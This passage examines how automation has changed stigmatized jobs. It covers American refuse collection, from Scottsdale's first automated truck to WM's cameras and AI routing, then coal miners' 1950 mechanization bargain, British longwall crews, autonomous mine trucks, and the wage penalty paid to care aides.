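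The claim to a job that nobody else would take is harder to replace. Petitioners before the Delhi High Court want the city to make about 2,000 contract sewer workers permanent and to give a government job to one dependent of each worker who has died, according to LiveLaw. Permanent posts would restore some of the security that the sweepers lost in the 1880s. But if the dependents' jobs are all in sanitation, the dead workers' children will inherit the occupation along with the income. Much the same hiring rule kept Ahmedabad's sweepers in their place.

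## Garbage trucks in American cities: from crews to single drivers

Officials in Ahmedabad and Delhi could nearly always find someone to clean the sewers because caste kept sweepers in the job, but Scottsdale, Arizona, a suburb of Phoenix, couldn't hold on to its refuse collectors. Staff turnover in 1968 was 91%, and some new hires quit before the end of their first day. The next year the city started testing a truck that could empty bins without anyone touching them. Hundreds of American cities now use such trucks, while others, especially dense ones, still send out crews who load by hand.

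### Scottsdale's mechanical arm

This story comes from *Automation of Residential Refuse Collection*, the City of Scottsdale's winning entry for an award for Arizona's best public works projects of the twentieth century. The city had good reason to stress the successes, though it also describes many breakdowns.

In the 1960s a driver and two loaders worked the alleys with a pickup truck that pulled four open trailers, which they filled by hand. Summer temperatures there often passed 120°F. Wages were very low, injuries were frequent and the job had a poor image. Marc Stragier, the public works director, often worked alongside the crews, and he asked every visiting equipment salesman when his company would have an automated truck. He eventually designed one with a local dealer, and the city won a federal grant to test it.

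The first truck, which a frustrated mechanic nicknamed Godzilla, went into service in August 1969. It dropped its first container into its own hopper and took about 30 seconds to empty each one. After several redesigns, drivers using a modified helicopter joystick could empty a shared alley container in 18 seconds, and an experienced driver on a street route needed under ten seconds for a smaller one. By 1974 the city had five mechanized routes and three manual ones.

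Residents liked the change. The city surveyed households in the test neighborhoods before, during and after a six-month trial, and the share who said the city did an excellent job of collecting refuse rose from 60% to 94%. People lined the alleys to watch the truck. But households were rating the service, which now included new bins from the city, so the results don't show what they thought of the collectors.

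There is less evidence about the workers themselves. In six months of 1973, the nine men still on manual routes had 18 injuries, an annual rate of four per man. The city calls later injuries among drivers of mechanized trucks "a rarity" but gives no number. Output rose from 90 tons per worker a month to more than 270. Collectors became "skilled equipment operators" in air-conditioned cabs, and the city says their salaries reflect that skill. It gives no figures for those salaries or for later turnover, the problem that started the project.

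### One driver instead of a crew

With an automated side loader, the driver stops beside a standard wheeled cart, and a mechanical arm grips it, tips it into the truck and sets it down again. The arm needs a clear curb, so it works badly on narrow streets and streets full of parked cars. MTAS's *Residential Refuse Collection Technologies*, a guide for Tennessee cities, estimates that one person with a side loader can serve 950 homes a day, while a crew of three with a rear loader can serve 800. That is about three and a half times as many homes per worker. At that rate, the driver has about 30 seconds per home in an eight-hour shift, and less after subtracting the trip to the landfill.

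The small city of Seymour, Indiana, replaced three rear loaders and their three-person crews with two automated trucks and two drivers (Fickes 2011, *Automatic for the Hauler*). The old crews had needed five full days to serve 6,300 households, while the new drivers were back before noon each day. The city laid nobody off. Several workers retired and the rest moved to other jobs.

Seymour's injury claims fell from $53,000 in nine months to nothing in the next full year. Some of that drop would be expected because two workers have fewer accidents than nine. At the old rate per worker, two drivers would have had about $12,000 in claims over nine months. Cities may also be more likely to buy new trucks after an unusually bad year. Fickes notes that, as of 2011, no broad research had confirmed the safety benefits that nearly every hauler reported.

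The safety gain is still very likely real. Drivers no longer lift cans or risk falling off the step, and there is no helper for the truck to crush. Republic Services, one of the largest American haulers, said that such crushing accidents were causing four to seven serious or fatal injuries a year across the industry. An executive at WM (formerly Waste Management), which has the largest collection fleet in North America, told the trade publication Waste Dive in 2022 that moving from rear loaders to automated trucks cut injury rates by at least half.

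Nationally, collection workers had 4.2 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in 2025, down from 5.0 the year before (Quinn, 2026, *Collection worker injuries down, but landfill injuries up in 2025*). Rates were higher at landfills (4.7) and at recycling plants, where people sort materials (5.1). The collection rates combine automated and manual routes, so they can't show how much of the fall is due to automated trucks.

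The same WM executive said that automation halved employee turnover. That could happen without anybody liking the work more, if the jobs it removed had higher turnover than the jobs that remained. WM's chief executive has put turnover among workers on the back of trucks as high as 50%, according to Gettysburg Connection's *Waste Management to Cut 5,000 Jobs by 2026, Relying More on Automation*. Driver turnover was 15.7% in late 2025, according to WM's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). At those rates, a crew with one driver and two helpers would average about 39% turnover. Removing the helpers would lower the average to 15.7%, even if drivers felt exactly as they had before.

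Drivers of heavy trucks need a commercial license whether or not the truck has a mechanical arm, so most of them gained no new qualification from automation. The occupation became more skilled mainly because it no longer included workers without a license.

### Helpers on the back of the truck

Where crews remain, the workers who load the trucks are called helpers or, in New Orleans, hoppers. Type Investigations reported in 2018 that drivers for New York's private haulers, which collect from businesses at night, tended to be full-time employees, while helpers were often contract workers with unstable hours. Some companies paid helpers as little as $80 a shift, however long it lasted, with no overtime or health benefits.

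Helpers have considerable skill. A good one memorizes the route, jumps off before the truck stops, drags the bags to the street and sprints ahead to prepare the next few stops. One driver said a good helper made the difference between a 10-hour night and a 15-hour one. But his helpers changed from night to night, and workers the company can easily replace have little power to demand more pay for working fast.

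That driver also shared the stigma, because drivers on these trucks load garbage too. He avoided the subway after work because other riders moved away from the smell. A prison record had shut him out of most other jobs, so he had started as a helper, with no training. After two years he earned a commercial license, and his pay rose from $120 to $200 a night. His helper, an 18-year-old immigrant from Yemen, later became a driver too. Automated trucks eliminate the helper job in which both of them started.

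The same driver later worked for a company whose truck did the lifting, and he posted photographs of himself at the wheel. His pride in the truck fits the idea that machines can shield their users from stigma. But the job also had day shifts and free weekends, and the truck was in good repair, so the lifting machinery may not have been the main reason for his pride.

New York's city sanitation department shows how much the terms of employment matter. Its workers also handled garbage, but they had a median base pay of $69,000, a pension and nearly four weeks' paid vacation. In 2015, more than 68,000 people took the entrance exam for about 500 openings a year. Private workers talked about city workers as if they had won a lottery. The city's workforce was 55% white, while the private workforce was more than 60% minority, so the better jobs went more often to people who already had more social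 standing.

Hoppers in New Orleans went on strike in May 2020, early in the pandemic, for $15 an hour, hazard pay and better protective equipment. They rode on the trucks of Metro Service Group, a city contractor, but a staffing agency employed them at about $10.25 an hour. Metro kept the trucks running with replacements, including prisoners on work release. The hoppers did essential work in an emergency, but they worked for the city only through two companies and could be replaced by the next morning, which put them in much the same position as the agency helper in the worked wage example.

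### What drivers and helpers earn

Federal wage statistics blur drivers and helpers together. The main category, refuse and recyclable material collectors, covers people who load trucks and adds that they "may drive truck". Other refuse drivers may end up among ordinary truck drivers. No public national series follows drivers and helpers separately, and none compares automated routes with manual ones. Type Investigations gives figures for three private employers in New York, from about 2015 to 2017:

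| Employer and measure | Helper | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| Viking Sanitation, per night | $120 | $200 |
| Action Carting, starting pay per hour | $16 | $23 |
| IESI, per year with overtime | $70,000–85,000 | $80,000–110,000 |

The helper earned 60% of the driver's pay at Viking and 70% at Action. At IESI, where the Teamsters represented the workers, the midpoint of the helpers' pay range was about 82% of the midpoint of the drivers'. A strong union may narrow the gap, but Action was also unionized, and these figures cover only three employers and measure pay differently at each.

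In 1985 a helper at a private New York hauler started at $16 an hour, or about $36 in 2017 prices. In 2017 Action, which had a reputation as one of the better employers, paid new helpers about $16. The starting wage had lost more than half its buying power, although helpers were still loading by hand.

Almost all workers at private haulers once belonged to the same Teamsters local, which negotiated for the whole city. In the 1990s, prosecutors broke up a Mafia-controlled cartel of haulers that fixed prices. Non-union companies then moved in, along with "independent" unions that were friendlier to employers. One of these unions had a contract that permanently set starting pay at 25 cents above the minimum wage. These changes reduced workers' share of the gap between the lowest wage they would accept and the highest wage employers would pay. That highest wage probably fell too, because haulers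 could no longer overcharge their customers.

Any study of automation's effect on helpers' pay would have to separate it from the effects of other changes, such as a new contractor or a weaker union. Either could cause pay to fall after a city bought automated trucks, and either could explain helpers' low pay in cities that bought none.

### Strikes, from Memphis to Orange County

Two deaths in a garbage truck set off the most famous strike by American refuse collectors. On February 1, 1968, Echol Cole and Robert Walker were sheltering from the rain in the back of a Memphis truck when its compactor started and crushed them. Eleven days later about 1,300 workers, nearly all of them Black, went on strike for union recognition, higher pay and safer conditions. They carried placards that read "I Am a Man". Martin Luther King Jr. came to Memphis to support them and was assassinated there on April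 4. On April 16 the city agreed to recognize the union and raise wages.

Memphis and Scottsdale had similar complaints about low pay and injuries in the same year. Scottsdale's managers responded by automating collection, while Memphis's workers won a union and continued to load by hand. The western cities that automated first generally had fewer union contracts that could hinder automation than older cities in the East and Midwest. Scottsdale's managers asked employees for ideas on fixing the trucks, which improved the machines but gave employees no say over how many workers the city would need.

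Refuse workers still strike, with varying results. In July 2025 about 9,000 Philadelphia city workers, including refuse collectors, struck for eight days. They settled for raises of 3% a year after asking for considerably more. The same month, about 450 Republic workers around Boston began a strike that lasted more than two months, and Teamsters in other states supported them by refusing to cross picket lines.

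In 2026 a Teamsters local in Southern California tried to gain leverage by arranging for contracts covering thousands of workers to expire together on September 30 (Rosengren, *Teamsters approve agreements with WM, Republic in California*, 2026). The date passed without a deal, according to Teamsters Local 396's *CONTRACTS EXPIRE FOR CLOSE TO 4,000 SOUTHERN CALIFORNIA SANITATION WORKERS* (2026). By late October about 1,900 workers at Republic and 700 at WM had ratified new contracts, according to *Waste Management Teamsters in LA, Orange Counties Approve Contract* (2026), while talks with several smaller local haulers continued. Shared expiry dates make it harder for a hauler to cover a strike with crews from a neighboring company, which could matter more as each company employs fewer people.

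Orange County's own waste and public works staff held a separate strike that autumn. It lasted nearly a month, and 94% of members approved the two-year contract that ended it, according to *Orange County Teamsters Approve New Labor Contract* (2026). The contract included an 8% raise and came amid worries that trash would back up at the landfills over the holidays (Biesiada, 2026, *Teamsters Ratify New Contract, 8% Raise Ends Strike*). Striking at a landfill gives workers leverage because every truck in the area needs somewhere to unload.

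### Jobs that disappear without layoffs

WM said in 2022 that it would cut 5,000 to 7,000 jobs by 2026, entirely by not replacing workers who left. Its chief executive, Jim Fish, said the aim was to depend less on "certain high-turnover jobs". Government Technology reported that WM planned to cut about 1,000 positions in 2025, some 650 of them on trucks. WM automates jobs only when they are vacant, as firms do in Leduc and Liu's model.

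High turnover lets a company eliminate helper jobs quickly without laying anyone off. If a company has 1,000 helpers, half of whom leave each year, and it stops hiring, 500 remain after one year and 250 after two. The people who lose most are those who would have been hired next. They aren't included in layoff counts and have no union to represent them. In New York, they would include many people leaving prison.

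WM and Republic say they help helpers train for a commercial license. Becoming a driver is probably the best outcome automation offers helpers, since a driver at Viking earned two-thirds more than a helper. But there aren't enough driving jobs on the same routes for everyone. Seymour needed two drivers where it had employed nine people, so most helpers can become drivers only if their company is growing or its older drivers are leaving.

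### Cameras and AI routing

Drivers who remain work under much closer observation. WM's president, John Morris, told Waste Dive in 2025 that this began about 15 years earlier, when the company wanted its West Coast drivers to photograph overloaded containers so that sales staff could follow up with the customers. The drivers wouldn't do it under their union contract, so WM looked for technology that would. Now every truck on its commercial front-loading routes records images of each pickup, software processes nearly all of them, and a team in India checks some. The union could stop WM from adding the task to the drivers' job, but not from automating it.

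WM also uses AI to detect unsafe driving, and Morris says managers use the results to coach drivers, not discipline them. Warning a driver who follows other vehicles too closely could well save lives, but it doesn't fix a bad schedule. At Action Carting, managers showed drivers videos of colleagues falling asleep at the wheel while drivers continued to work shifts of 10 to 14 hours, six days a week.

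Haulers now expect large savings from AI route planning. Waste Dive's *Waste industry leaders increasingly adopt AI for routing, pricing, safety* (2026) reports that Waste Connections will spend about $100 million on seven AI projects, including new routing for its 14,000 trucks. Republic has said each minute it saves across its routes is worth $5 million a year. Hourly drivers lose pay for every minute saved unless the company adds stops, while flat-rate drivers gain only if it doesn't. Seymour's drivers finished by noon, but the New York driver said his routes kept getting longer while his nightly pay stayed the same.

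Automation is also eliminating office jobs. Republic takes about 11 million customer calls a year, and its chief executive thinks AI could handle about half. He said the company was "starting to take out some heads". GFL Environmental, by contrast, used AI tools to build a feature that lets employees withdraw part of their wages before payday, after managers heard complaints about the two-week wait.

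### The driverless landfill

Morris said in 2025 that driverless trucks were not close to being used on residential streets, because of the children and traffic they would meet. Landfills are easier to automate. In late 2025 WM began using a remote-controlled bulldozer at its landfill in Marana, Arizona. An operator still drives it, but from a climate-controlled room with a joystick, pedals and screens, away from the heat and dust, according to WM's *Driving the “Landfill of the Future”* (2026). WM (2026) announced in August that its next step is to test an autonomous compactor that Caterpillar developed. Fish has called for a "significant percentage" of the company's heavy equipment to be autonomous by 2030.

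WM says it still needs skilled operators, and Morris expects them to learn new skills and oversee several machines at different sites. An operator who oversees four machines could reasonably ask for more money than one who drives a single bulldozer, but the company would also need fewer operators. Many current operators may retire before then, since their average age was nearly 53 in 2025, according to Black Enterprise.

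Remote control could also weaken strikes. Morris pointed out that someone in a room like a gaming room could run the equipment from anywhere, which would help at isolated landfills where few people want to work. It would also let a company use operators in another state to keep a landfill open during a local strike, unless the union had negotiated a rule against it.

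## Coal and metal mines: fewer miners, better paid

Refuse workers' unions have mostly had to react to machines that employers had already chosen, but the American coal miners' union negotiated over mechanization. Around 1950 it agreed not to resist the machines in return for higher wages and a larger payment on every ton of coal for health care and pensions. Ten years later nearly 60% of West Virginia's mining jobs were gone, and the remaining miners earned far more per day than before.

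### A dirty job with a strong union

Ashforth and Kreiner class mining as physically tainted work. In *Shared fate and social comparison*, which draws on 32 interviews in South African gold mines, workers were aware of the stigma and felt that they faced it together, though they also compared themselves with one another in ways that strained the group. Miners also took pride in their strength. The former miners in *Miners' Bodies and Masculine Identity* still spoke in old age of what their bodies could do when they were young, despite the damage the work had done to them.

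Danger probably helped to build the unions, because a miner's life depends on how carefully the people around him prop up the roof. The United Mine Workers of America was formed in 1890, became the country's largest union by 1900 and had almost 500,000 members in 1924, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1973). The country couldn't do without coal. In March 1950, with about 370,000 miners on strike, President Truman told Congress that coal stocks were almost exhausted. Price (2008), in *The Impact of the Mechanization of the Coal Mining Industry*, notes that the federal government had taken over the mines five times since 1943 to keep them running.

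### Machines and the 1950 agreement

Machines took over coal mining one task at a time. By 1913 they were cutting half of the country's soft coal, but men still shoveled it into cars by hand. Loading machines spread from the 1920s, and the share of underground coal they loaded rose from under 10% in 1930 to nearly two-thirds in 1948. The continuous miner, introduced in 1948, cut and loaded coal in a single operation, and by about 1970 it produced 56% of underground coal. Strip mining, which needs less than half as many workers per ton, grew from under 5% of output in 1930 to about 44% in 1970.

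John L. Lewis, the union's president, had long accepted machines. When an Indiana branch proposed gradually removing them in 1934, he argued for shorter hours and better pay instead. By the late 1940s coal was losing customers to oil, and Lewis decided to use the union's power to reorganize the industry, according to *Mechanization Agreement* (David, 2024). High wages would push employers to buy machines and close the mines that couldn't afford them.

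There was a case for a smaller workforce even without machines. Price cites a 1950 newspaper estimate that the mines employed 400,000 people, but that 300,000 working 200 days a year could have dug all the coal needed. Divided among 400,000, that work comes to 150 days each. At the same daily wage, cutting the workforce to 300,000 would have raised each remaining miner's yearly income by a third.

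The union's members may not have known what they were giving up. Price dates the concession to a January 1951 amendment, and found no mention of machines in the text the union printed for its members. He describes the concession as a gentlemen's agreement that Lewis and the operators reached in secret talks. The published changes were a raise of $1.60 a day and new contract dates. The miners had a great deal of bargaining power in 1950, but much less say within their own union. Lewis appointed the officers in many districts, so members who disliked the policy had few ways to change it.

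### Employment, pay and deaths

Official figures show how quickly the bargain changed the industry. *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*, a table from the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration, gives the number of miners and deaths each year. The pay column gives the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for the daily union rate of Appalachian trackmen, who laid the rails underground.

| Year | Coal miners | Deaths per 1,000 miners | Trackman's daily pay at year end |
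|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 283,705 | 1.4 | $18.25 |
| 1956 | 260,285 | 1.7 | $21.45 |
| 1958 | 224,890 | 1.6 | $22.25 |
| 1960 | 189,679 | 1.7 | $24.25 |
| 1962 | 161,286 | 1.8 | $24.25 |

In eight years the number of miners fell by 43% and daily pay rose by 33%, while consumer prices rose by about 12%. Fewer miners died each year, but only because there were fewer of them, and the risk to each one did not fall. The continuous miner, a machine that replaced shoveling, threw up clouds of coal dust, and thousands more miners developed black lung, an often fatal disease, according to the West Virginia Encyclopedia's *Coal Mine Mechanization*.

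The union spread the gains fairly evenly among the miners who stayed. Nearly every raise was the same number of dollars for everyone. The lowest-paid group of underground workers, which included pumpers and general laborers, earned 84% as much as the operators of loading machines in 1950 and about 91% as much by 1966. By comparison, helpers at some of New York's private refuse haulers earned 60 to 70% of a driver's pay.

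Miners lost their pay lead over other workers. In January 1952 they earned about $87 a week, roughly 30% more than the average factory worker and more than any other major group in American industry. They got no raise between April 1959 and April 1964, and by the early 1970s they earned less than car and steel workers. Those who remain today are well paid. The National Mining Association's *Profile of the U.S. Coal Miner, 2024* (2025) reports average pay of $112,413 a year, though for a 47-hour week, and a workforce of only 66,789.

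The number of jobs the agreement itself destroyed is harder to determine. Price thinks the agreement was probably the main reason for West Virginia's decline. The state had about 119,600 miners in 1950 and lost nearly 71,000 of those jobs by 1960, while its coal output fell by about 17%. If output per miner had stayed the same, the drop in production would have eliminated about 20,000 jobs. The other 50,000 or so disappeared because machines and the closure of the least productive mines doubled output per miner.

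But most underground coal was already loaded by machine before 1950, so resistance by the union might only have delayed the change. Higher coal prices might also have driven customers to oil sooner. W. A. Boyle, a later president of the union, told a Senate committee in 1969 that without machines coal mining in America would have disappeared. He was defending the union's policy, but the industry did lose customers.

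### A royalty on every ton

The union's most original gain was its welfare and retirement fund. It began in 1946 under a contract that the union signed with the federal government, which was then running the mines. Operators paid the fund a royalty of 5 cents for each ton they produced, which rose to 10 cents in 1947, 20 in 1948, 30 in 1950 and 40 in 1952. The fund provided pensions of $100 a month, hospital and medical care, and benefits for widows and orphans.

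Charging a mine per ton rather than per worker protects a fund's income from automation. Suppose a mine produces 1,000 tons a day with 200 miners, then buys machines and produces the same amount with 100. At 40 cents a ton, it pays the fund $400 a day before and after. At $2 per miner per day, its payment would fall from $400 to $200.

The fund's royalty income still fell with coal output, which dropped by 20% in the decade after the agreement, according to Dissent's *The Breakdown of Labor's Social Contract*. In 1964 the union won a payment of 80 cents a ton on coal that unionized employers bought from mines that had paid no royalty, which made it harder for them to avoid the charge by buying from non-union producers. The basic rate stayed at 40 cents a ton until 1971, by which time inflation had cut its value by about a third.

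The trustees responded by cutting benefits, often for the people least able to work. In 1954 they ended the monthly cash payments to totally disabled miners. From 1960 a miner who lost his job kept his medical coverage for only a year. In 1961 the monthly pension fell from $100 to $75, and it did not return to $100 until late 1965.

The pension rules also shut out many miners whom machines had replaced. A miner had to be 60 and to have worked 20 of the 30 years before he applied. A man who went underground at 18 and lost his job at 45 had worked 27 years, but when he turned 60 only the 15 years since he was 30 counted, so he got nothing. In 1965 the trustees dropped the 30-year limit, but anyone who had already left the industry had to meet the old rule or go back to work for at least a year. A lawsuit filed in 1969 ended in a 1973 settlement that eased the rules for about 17,000 miners and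 widows, more than 20 years after the agreement.

### Who lost their jobs

Black miners lost the most. The historian Ronald Lewis concludes in *Black Coal Miners in America* that mechanization displaced them until they had almost disappeared from the coalfields. The West Virginia Encyclopedia reports that Black miners remembered managers always putting the first loading machines where Black men worked. The national contract did not extend seniority rights across a company's mines within a union district until 1968. Before that, a man whose section got the first machine had little claim to a job at the company's other mines.

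Memories like these can't show what managers intended, and some of the loss came before loading machines had spread widely. Black miners' share of West Virginia's mine workforce fell from more than 22% in 1930 to about 17% in 1940, during the Depression. Even so, the union's raises went to a workforce that included far fewer of the people who had loaded coal by hand, a change the average wage doesn't show.

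West Virginia also lost people. Its population fell by 7% in the 1950s, while the country's grew by more than 18%. McDowell County, in the southern coalfields, had 98,887 residents in 1950 and 35,233 in 1990. Myers studied two coal companies there and found that continuous mining machines let them dig more coal with fewer people, and that many who lost their jobs moved to the Midwest for work. According to Price, Lewis's biographers think he expected a slower decline, which the region could have absorbed. The agreement also offered nothing to young people in the coal towns, who would once have gone into the mines and now had to leave.

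### The longwall and British crews

In British mines, mechanization also harmed the miners who kept their jobs. Eric Trist, a researcher at the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, described this harm in a 1951 paper. According to Talking About Organizations, a podcast about management research, small teams using the older "hand-got" method dug coal from short faces and did every task themselves, which created strong bonds. The mechanized longwall method used one long face and split the work into a cycle of three shifts. The first shift cut under the coal and blasted it loose, the second shoveled it onto a conveyor, and the third moved the equipment forward.

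Each man now had one task, and supervisors took over the coordinating that teams had once done themselves. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls that supervision became coercive. Absence in the industry averaged 20%, many men left for factory jobs, and output did not keep up with the spread of machines. But miners in a new seam at Bamforth's old pit in Yorkshire had gone back to self-directed groups while using newer equipment, and there absence was low and output high.

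In a later, closer test, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwall faces in the same seam, at neighboring pits, with the same cutting machinery (*Alternative Work Organizations*). On the conventional face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each paid separately for its own task. On the other face, 41 men shared one pay packet, chose their own assignments and rotated between tasks and shifts.

| Measure | Separate groups | One shared team |
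|---|---|---|
| Absence, all causes | 20.0% of shifts | 8.2% |
| Absence due to accidents | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Time spent on work outside the main cycle | 32% | 0.5% |
| Output as a share of the face's potential | 78% | 95% |

The separate groups made work for each other. The men who shoveled coal left behind an average of 11% of it, which the next shift had to clear before starting its own job. Nobody objected much, because the clearing was paid. On the shared face, a careless job meant unpaid work for a teammate, or for the same man a week later.

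The comparison covers only one conventional face and one shared face, and Trist and colleagues warn that the best conventional faces probably beat the worst shared ones. The men on the shared face had also chosen their own teammates, so they may have been unusually cooperative. A second comparison partly deals with this self-selection, because it covered two shared teams that had both chosen their own members and worked in the same pit under the same contract. One team rotated tasks more freely than the other. When the work got heavier, one-day absences doubled in the team that rotated less and did not change in the other. At least here, the damage to the crews came largely from how managers divided the work, and the same machines allowed a better arrangement.

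Other researchers think British miners lost less independence than Trist's account suggests. Allsop and Wray, in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, argue that the groups kept much of their control as new machines and pay systems were introduced, and lost it only when full automation brought surveillance that let managers see how the work was done. *Miners identity and the changing face of the labour process*, which draws on interviews at five of Britain's last deep mines, also reports closer monitoring, though managers never had complete control.

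### Driverless trucks and distant control rooms

The newest mining machines remove workers from the mine altogether. Companies had installed 183 fleets of autonomous or semi-autonomous mining equipment by 2022, 44% of them in Australia, according to *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024). In the Pilbara, an iron ore region in Western Australia, more than 90% of Rio Tinto's haul trucks drive themselves, the trade magazine MINE reported in April 2026. Controllers oversee them from Perth, about 1,500 kilometers away.

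Mines automated haul trucks first because the trucks repeat the same routes in a closed area, while drilling, blasting and repairs are less predictable, as MINE explained in August 2026. If Autor and Thompson's model of expertise is right, automating the trucks should leave fewer but more skilled jobs at higher pay, since driving a truck takes less training than repairing one. Control room pay is harder to predict. Many Australian miners fly in for weeks at a time and live in camps, and part of their pay makes up for that. The managing director of Cameron Facilities told MINE that the work is dangerous and that depression sets in when workers return to their rooms at night. A controller who sleeps at home could earn less than a driver did and still be better off.

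A city job with regular hours could also attract more women, who make up only about 7% of American coal miners. Under Goldin's theory of prestige, the men already there might resist their entry, especially because outsiders can't see the technology that has changed the job. Companies that train former drivers for their control rooms will probably keep a mostly male workforce, while those that recruit in the city may leave the drivers without jobs.

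Indigenous workers may lose the most from automation. Holcombe and Kemp report in *Indigenous peoples and mine automation* that Indigenous employment in mining grew to record levels over two decades, especially in Australia and Canada, helped by local agreements, government rules and company commitments. Automation could reverse this because it replaces routine jobs, which Indigenous miners hold in disproportionate numbers. This is a forecast, but it resembles what happened to Black miners in Appalachia, who lost the jobs that machines replaced first.

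Automation also reduces what nearby communities gain from a mine. IISD's *As Mines Become More Automated, What Happens to the Social Licence* predicts that companies will run most future mines from distant control centers, affecting local jobs and spending. A community that agreed to a mine in return for jobs loses much of what it was promised when driverless trucks replace the drivers. If its agreement included a royalty per ton, as the coal miners' did, the payments would continue no matter how few people the mine employed.

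### Why other workers may not get the same bargain

Other stigmatized workers would struggle to copy the 1950 agreement because the miners could stop the supply of energy to the whole country. Most refuse strikes affect one city, while a coal strike brought in the president. When Delhi's sweepers struck in 1889, the city defeated them. The miners' welfare fund came from a contract the federal government signed when it could not let the mines stay closed. Under Marshall's rules, workers gain most when they are hard to replace, and no employer could quickly find 370,000 substitute miners.

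The miners were also organized before machines became widespread, and they bargained with most of the industry at once. Industry-wide bargaining suited the larger operators, who could afford machines and expected high union wages to drive smaller rivals out of business. Coal prices stayed stable even as output fell. A union that represents workers at one refuse contractor can't offer its employer the same advantage, because a rival with cheaper labor can take the next contract. The Teamsters came closer to industry-wide bargaining in New York when one local negotiated for workers at almost all the city's private haulers, though a Mafia cartel was fixing prices there at the time.

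The miners also lost bargaining power as the mines mechanized. In 1966 an estimated 45,000 miners walked out, partly to demand larger crews, limits on outside contractors and a right to vacancies at their company's other mines. Several Midwestern companies had already agreed to such terms, but the national operators refused. The final settlement brought raises and paid holidays without the main job protections, and the Midwestern companies then dropped the protections they had agreed to. By the early 1970s the union had about 111,000 working members. It could still win higher pay, but it had accepted mechanization about 20 years earlier, when it was in a much stronger position to bargain over jobs.

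A few dozen controllers in Perth could in principle halt the ore trucks of a whole region, which would give each of them more power to disrupt production than a miner had in 1950. But the company could train managers to do their work. A stoppage would also cost the company sales without cutting off anyone's heating, so a government would have less reason to force a settlement.

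## Care work: lifting robots, monitoring and the tasks left to aides

A nursing home can't run a single shift without its aides, yet in many countries they earn little more than the minimum wage. Coal miners won high pay because the country could not go long without coal and they were willing to stop digging it. Aides' pay is low partly because walking out would leave people they know unwashed and unfed.

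Care work carries physical and social taint. Aides clean up urine and feces, tend sores and handle the dead. They also do a servant's tasks for people others often avoid, such as those with advanced dementia. Even so, American raters put eldercare aides well above garbage collectors in prestige, so low respect probably doesn't fully explain aides' low pay.

### The care penalty

The "care penalty" is the gap between what carers earn and what they would earn in a comparable job outside care. England, Budig and Folbre (2001), in *Wages of Virtue*, measured it using yearly interviews with 10,670 young Americans from 1982 to 1993. They defined care work as face-to-face service that develops the recipient's health or abilities, including the work of teachers and doctors as well as child care workers. They compared each person's pay in care jobs with the same person's pay in other jobs, so a fixed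 trait such as low ambition could not produce the gap. After allowing for experience, skill demands, union coverage and the share of women in the job, care work paid women 10% less and men 5% less.

The average covers large differences between occupations. Women in child care earned 41% less than expected. Medical workers below the rank of doctor, from registered nurses to orderlies, earned more than expected, and nurses had the largest advantage. The best-known estimate of the care penalty is therefore weak evidence that hospital aides suffer one.

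Budig, Hodges and England, in *Wages of Nurturant and Reproductive Care Workers*, used interviews with the same generation up to 2012 and separated face-to-face care from work such as cleaning, cooking and laundry. Face-to-face care paid women 14% less and men 11% less than comparable jobs. The other jobs paid nearly 30% less than jobs outside care, but the gap shrank to 1% for women and about 6% for men after the same adjustments. Much of the original gap came from differences in who held these jobs, since the workers had less schooling and experience, and were more often Black, than workers outside care.

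Entry requirements made a large difference to pay. These are the estimated effects on hourly wages, before any adjustment for the share of women in the job:

| Requirements | Typical jobs | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree and license | Registered nurses, doctors | +8% | +19% |
| Degree, looser licensing | Teachers, professors | −19% | −23% |
| License, no degree | Practical nurses, child care workers | −15% | −6% |
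| Neither | Janitors, domestic workers, food servers | −6% | −8% |

Nurses work with blood and excrement and still earn a bonus, so contact with bodies doesn't by itself lower pay. License and degree requirements limit how many people can compete for the job.

Folbre, Gautham and Smith (2023), in *Gender Inequality, Bargaining, and Pay in Care Services in the United States*, found that full-time workers in health, education and social services earned 19% less than similar workers in business services between 2014 and 2019. Among people who moved between the two sectors within a year, the gap was only 3%. These movers were few and unusual, and errors in recording people's industries would shrink the estimated gap, so the true figure probably lies between the two. People in care occupations who had no union earned about 24% less than managers, while those who had one earned about 14% less.

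### Why carers rarely threaten to leave

The economist Nancy Folbre (2017) thinks that carers' feelings for the people they look after weaken their bargaining position. In *The Care Penalty and Gender Inequality*, she calls carers "prisoners of love" and compares their position to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. The driver with more to fear from a crash usually swerves. If an employer refuses a raise and an aide refuses to work without one, the resident goes without care. The aide will have to see the resident suffer, or at least imagine it, so she gives way first, and an employer who knows this has little reason to offer more.

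The wage formula can include this by adding a term, c, for how much the aide would pay to avoid abandoning the residents. The lowest wage she will accept becomes o + d − c. Suppose she could earn $15 an hour in a clean job, would need $3 more to do dirty work, and works for a home that would pay up to $22. If she has no concern for the residents and wins half the gap between her minimum and the home's maximum, she earns $20. If c is $4 an hour, her minimum falls from $18 to $14 and her wage to $18. Concern lowers the wage by (1 − b)c, so the same level of concern lowers pay most for workers with the least bargaining power.

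England and colleagues accept that some of the pay penalty exists because carers enjoy helping people, which an economist might say makes up for the lower wage. But they point out that most jobs attract people who like them. Few people think racing drivers should be paid less because they enjoy danger, or managers because they enjoy control. An aide who stays because she likes her residents also gets something in return for accepting less pay, while one who stays because she fears what would happen to them does not.

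Other features of the work also weaken carers' bargaining power. An aide may know how to calm one man with dementia at bath time, but that knowledge is worth little to any other employer. Good care is also hard to measure, so she can't easily prove what she adds. Folbre and colleagues note that employers sometimes treat willingness to work for low pay as a sign of a caring character, which gives them a reason to keep pay low.

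A lifting robot could both strengthen and weaken an aide's bargaining position. If someone who didn't know the residents could use the robot to get them out of bed safely, the aide would worry less about leaving, but the home would also find her easier to replace. If c, the dollar value of her worry about leaving, fell from $4 to $2 and the most the home would pay fell from $22 to $20, her wage would stay at $18.

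### Passing the dirty tasks down

Hospitals have long handed unpleasant tasks to the grade below. In the 1950s Hughes described doctors passing tasks to nurses as medicine changed, while nurses, gaining professional standing, left their most menial tasks to aides and maids. These workers had nobody below them, so they ended up with the bedpans and soiled sheets. A new device can extend this pattern by giving one grade a cleaner, more technical job and leaving another to keep the device supplied.

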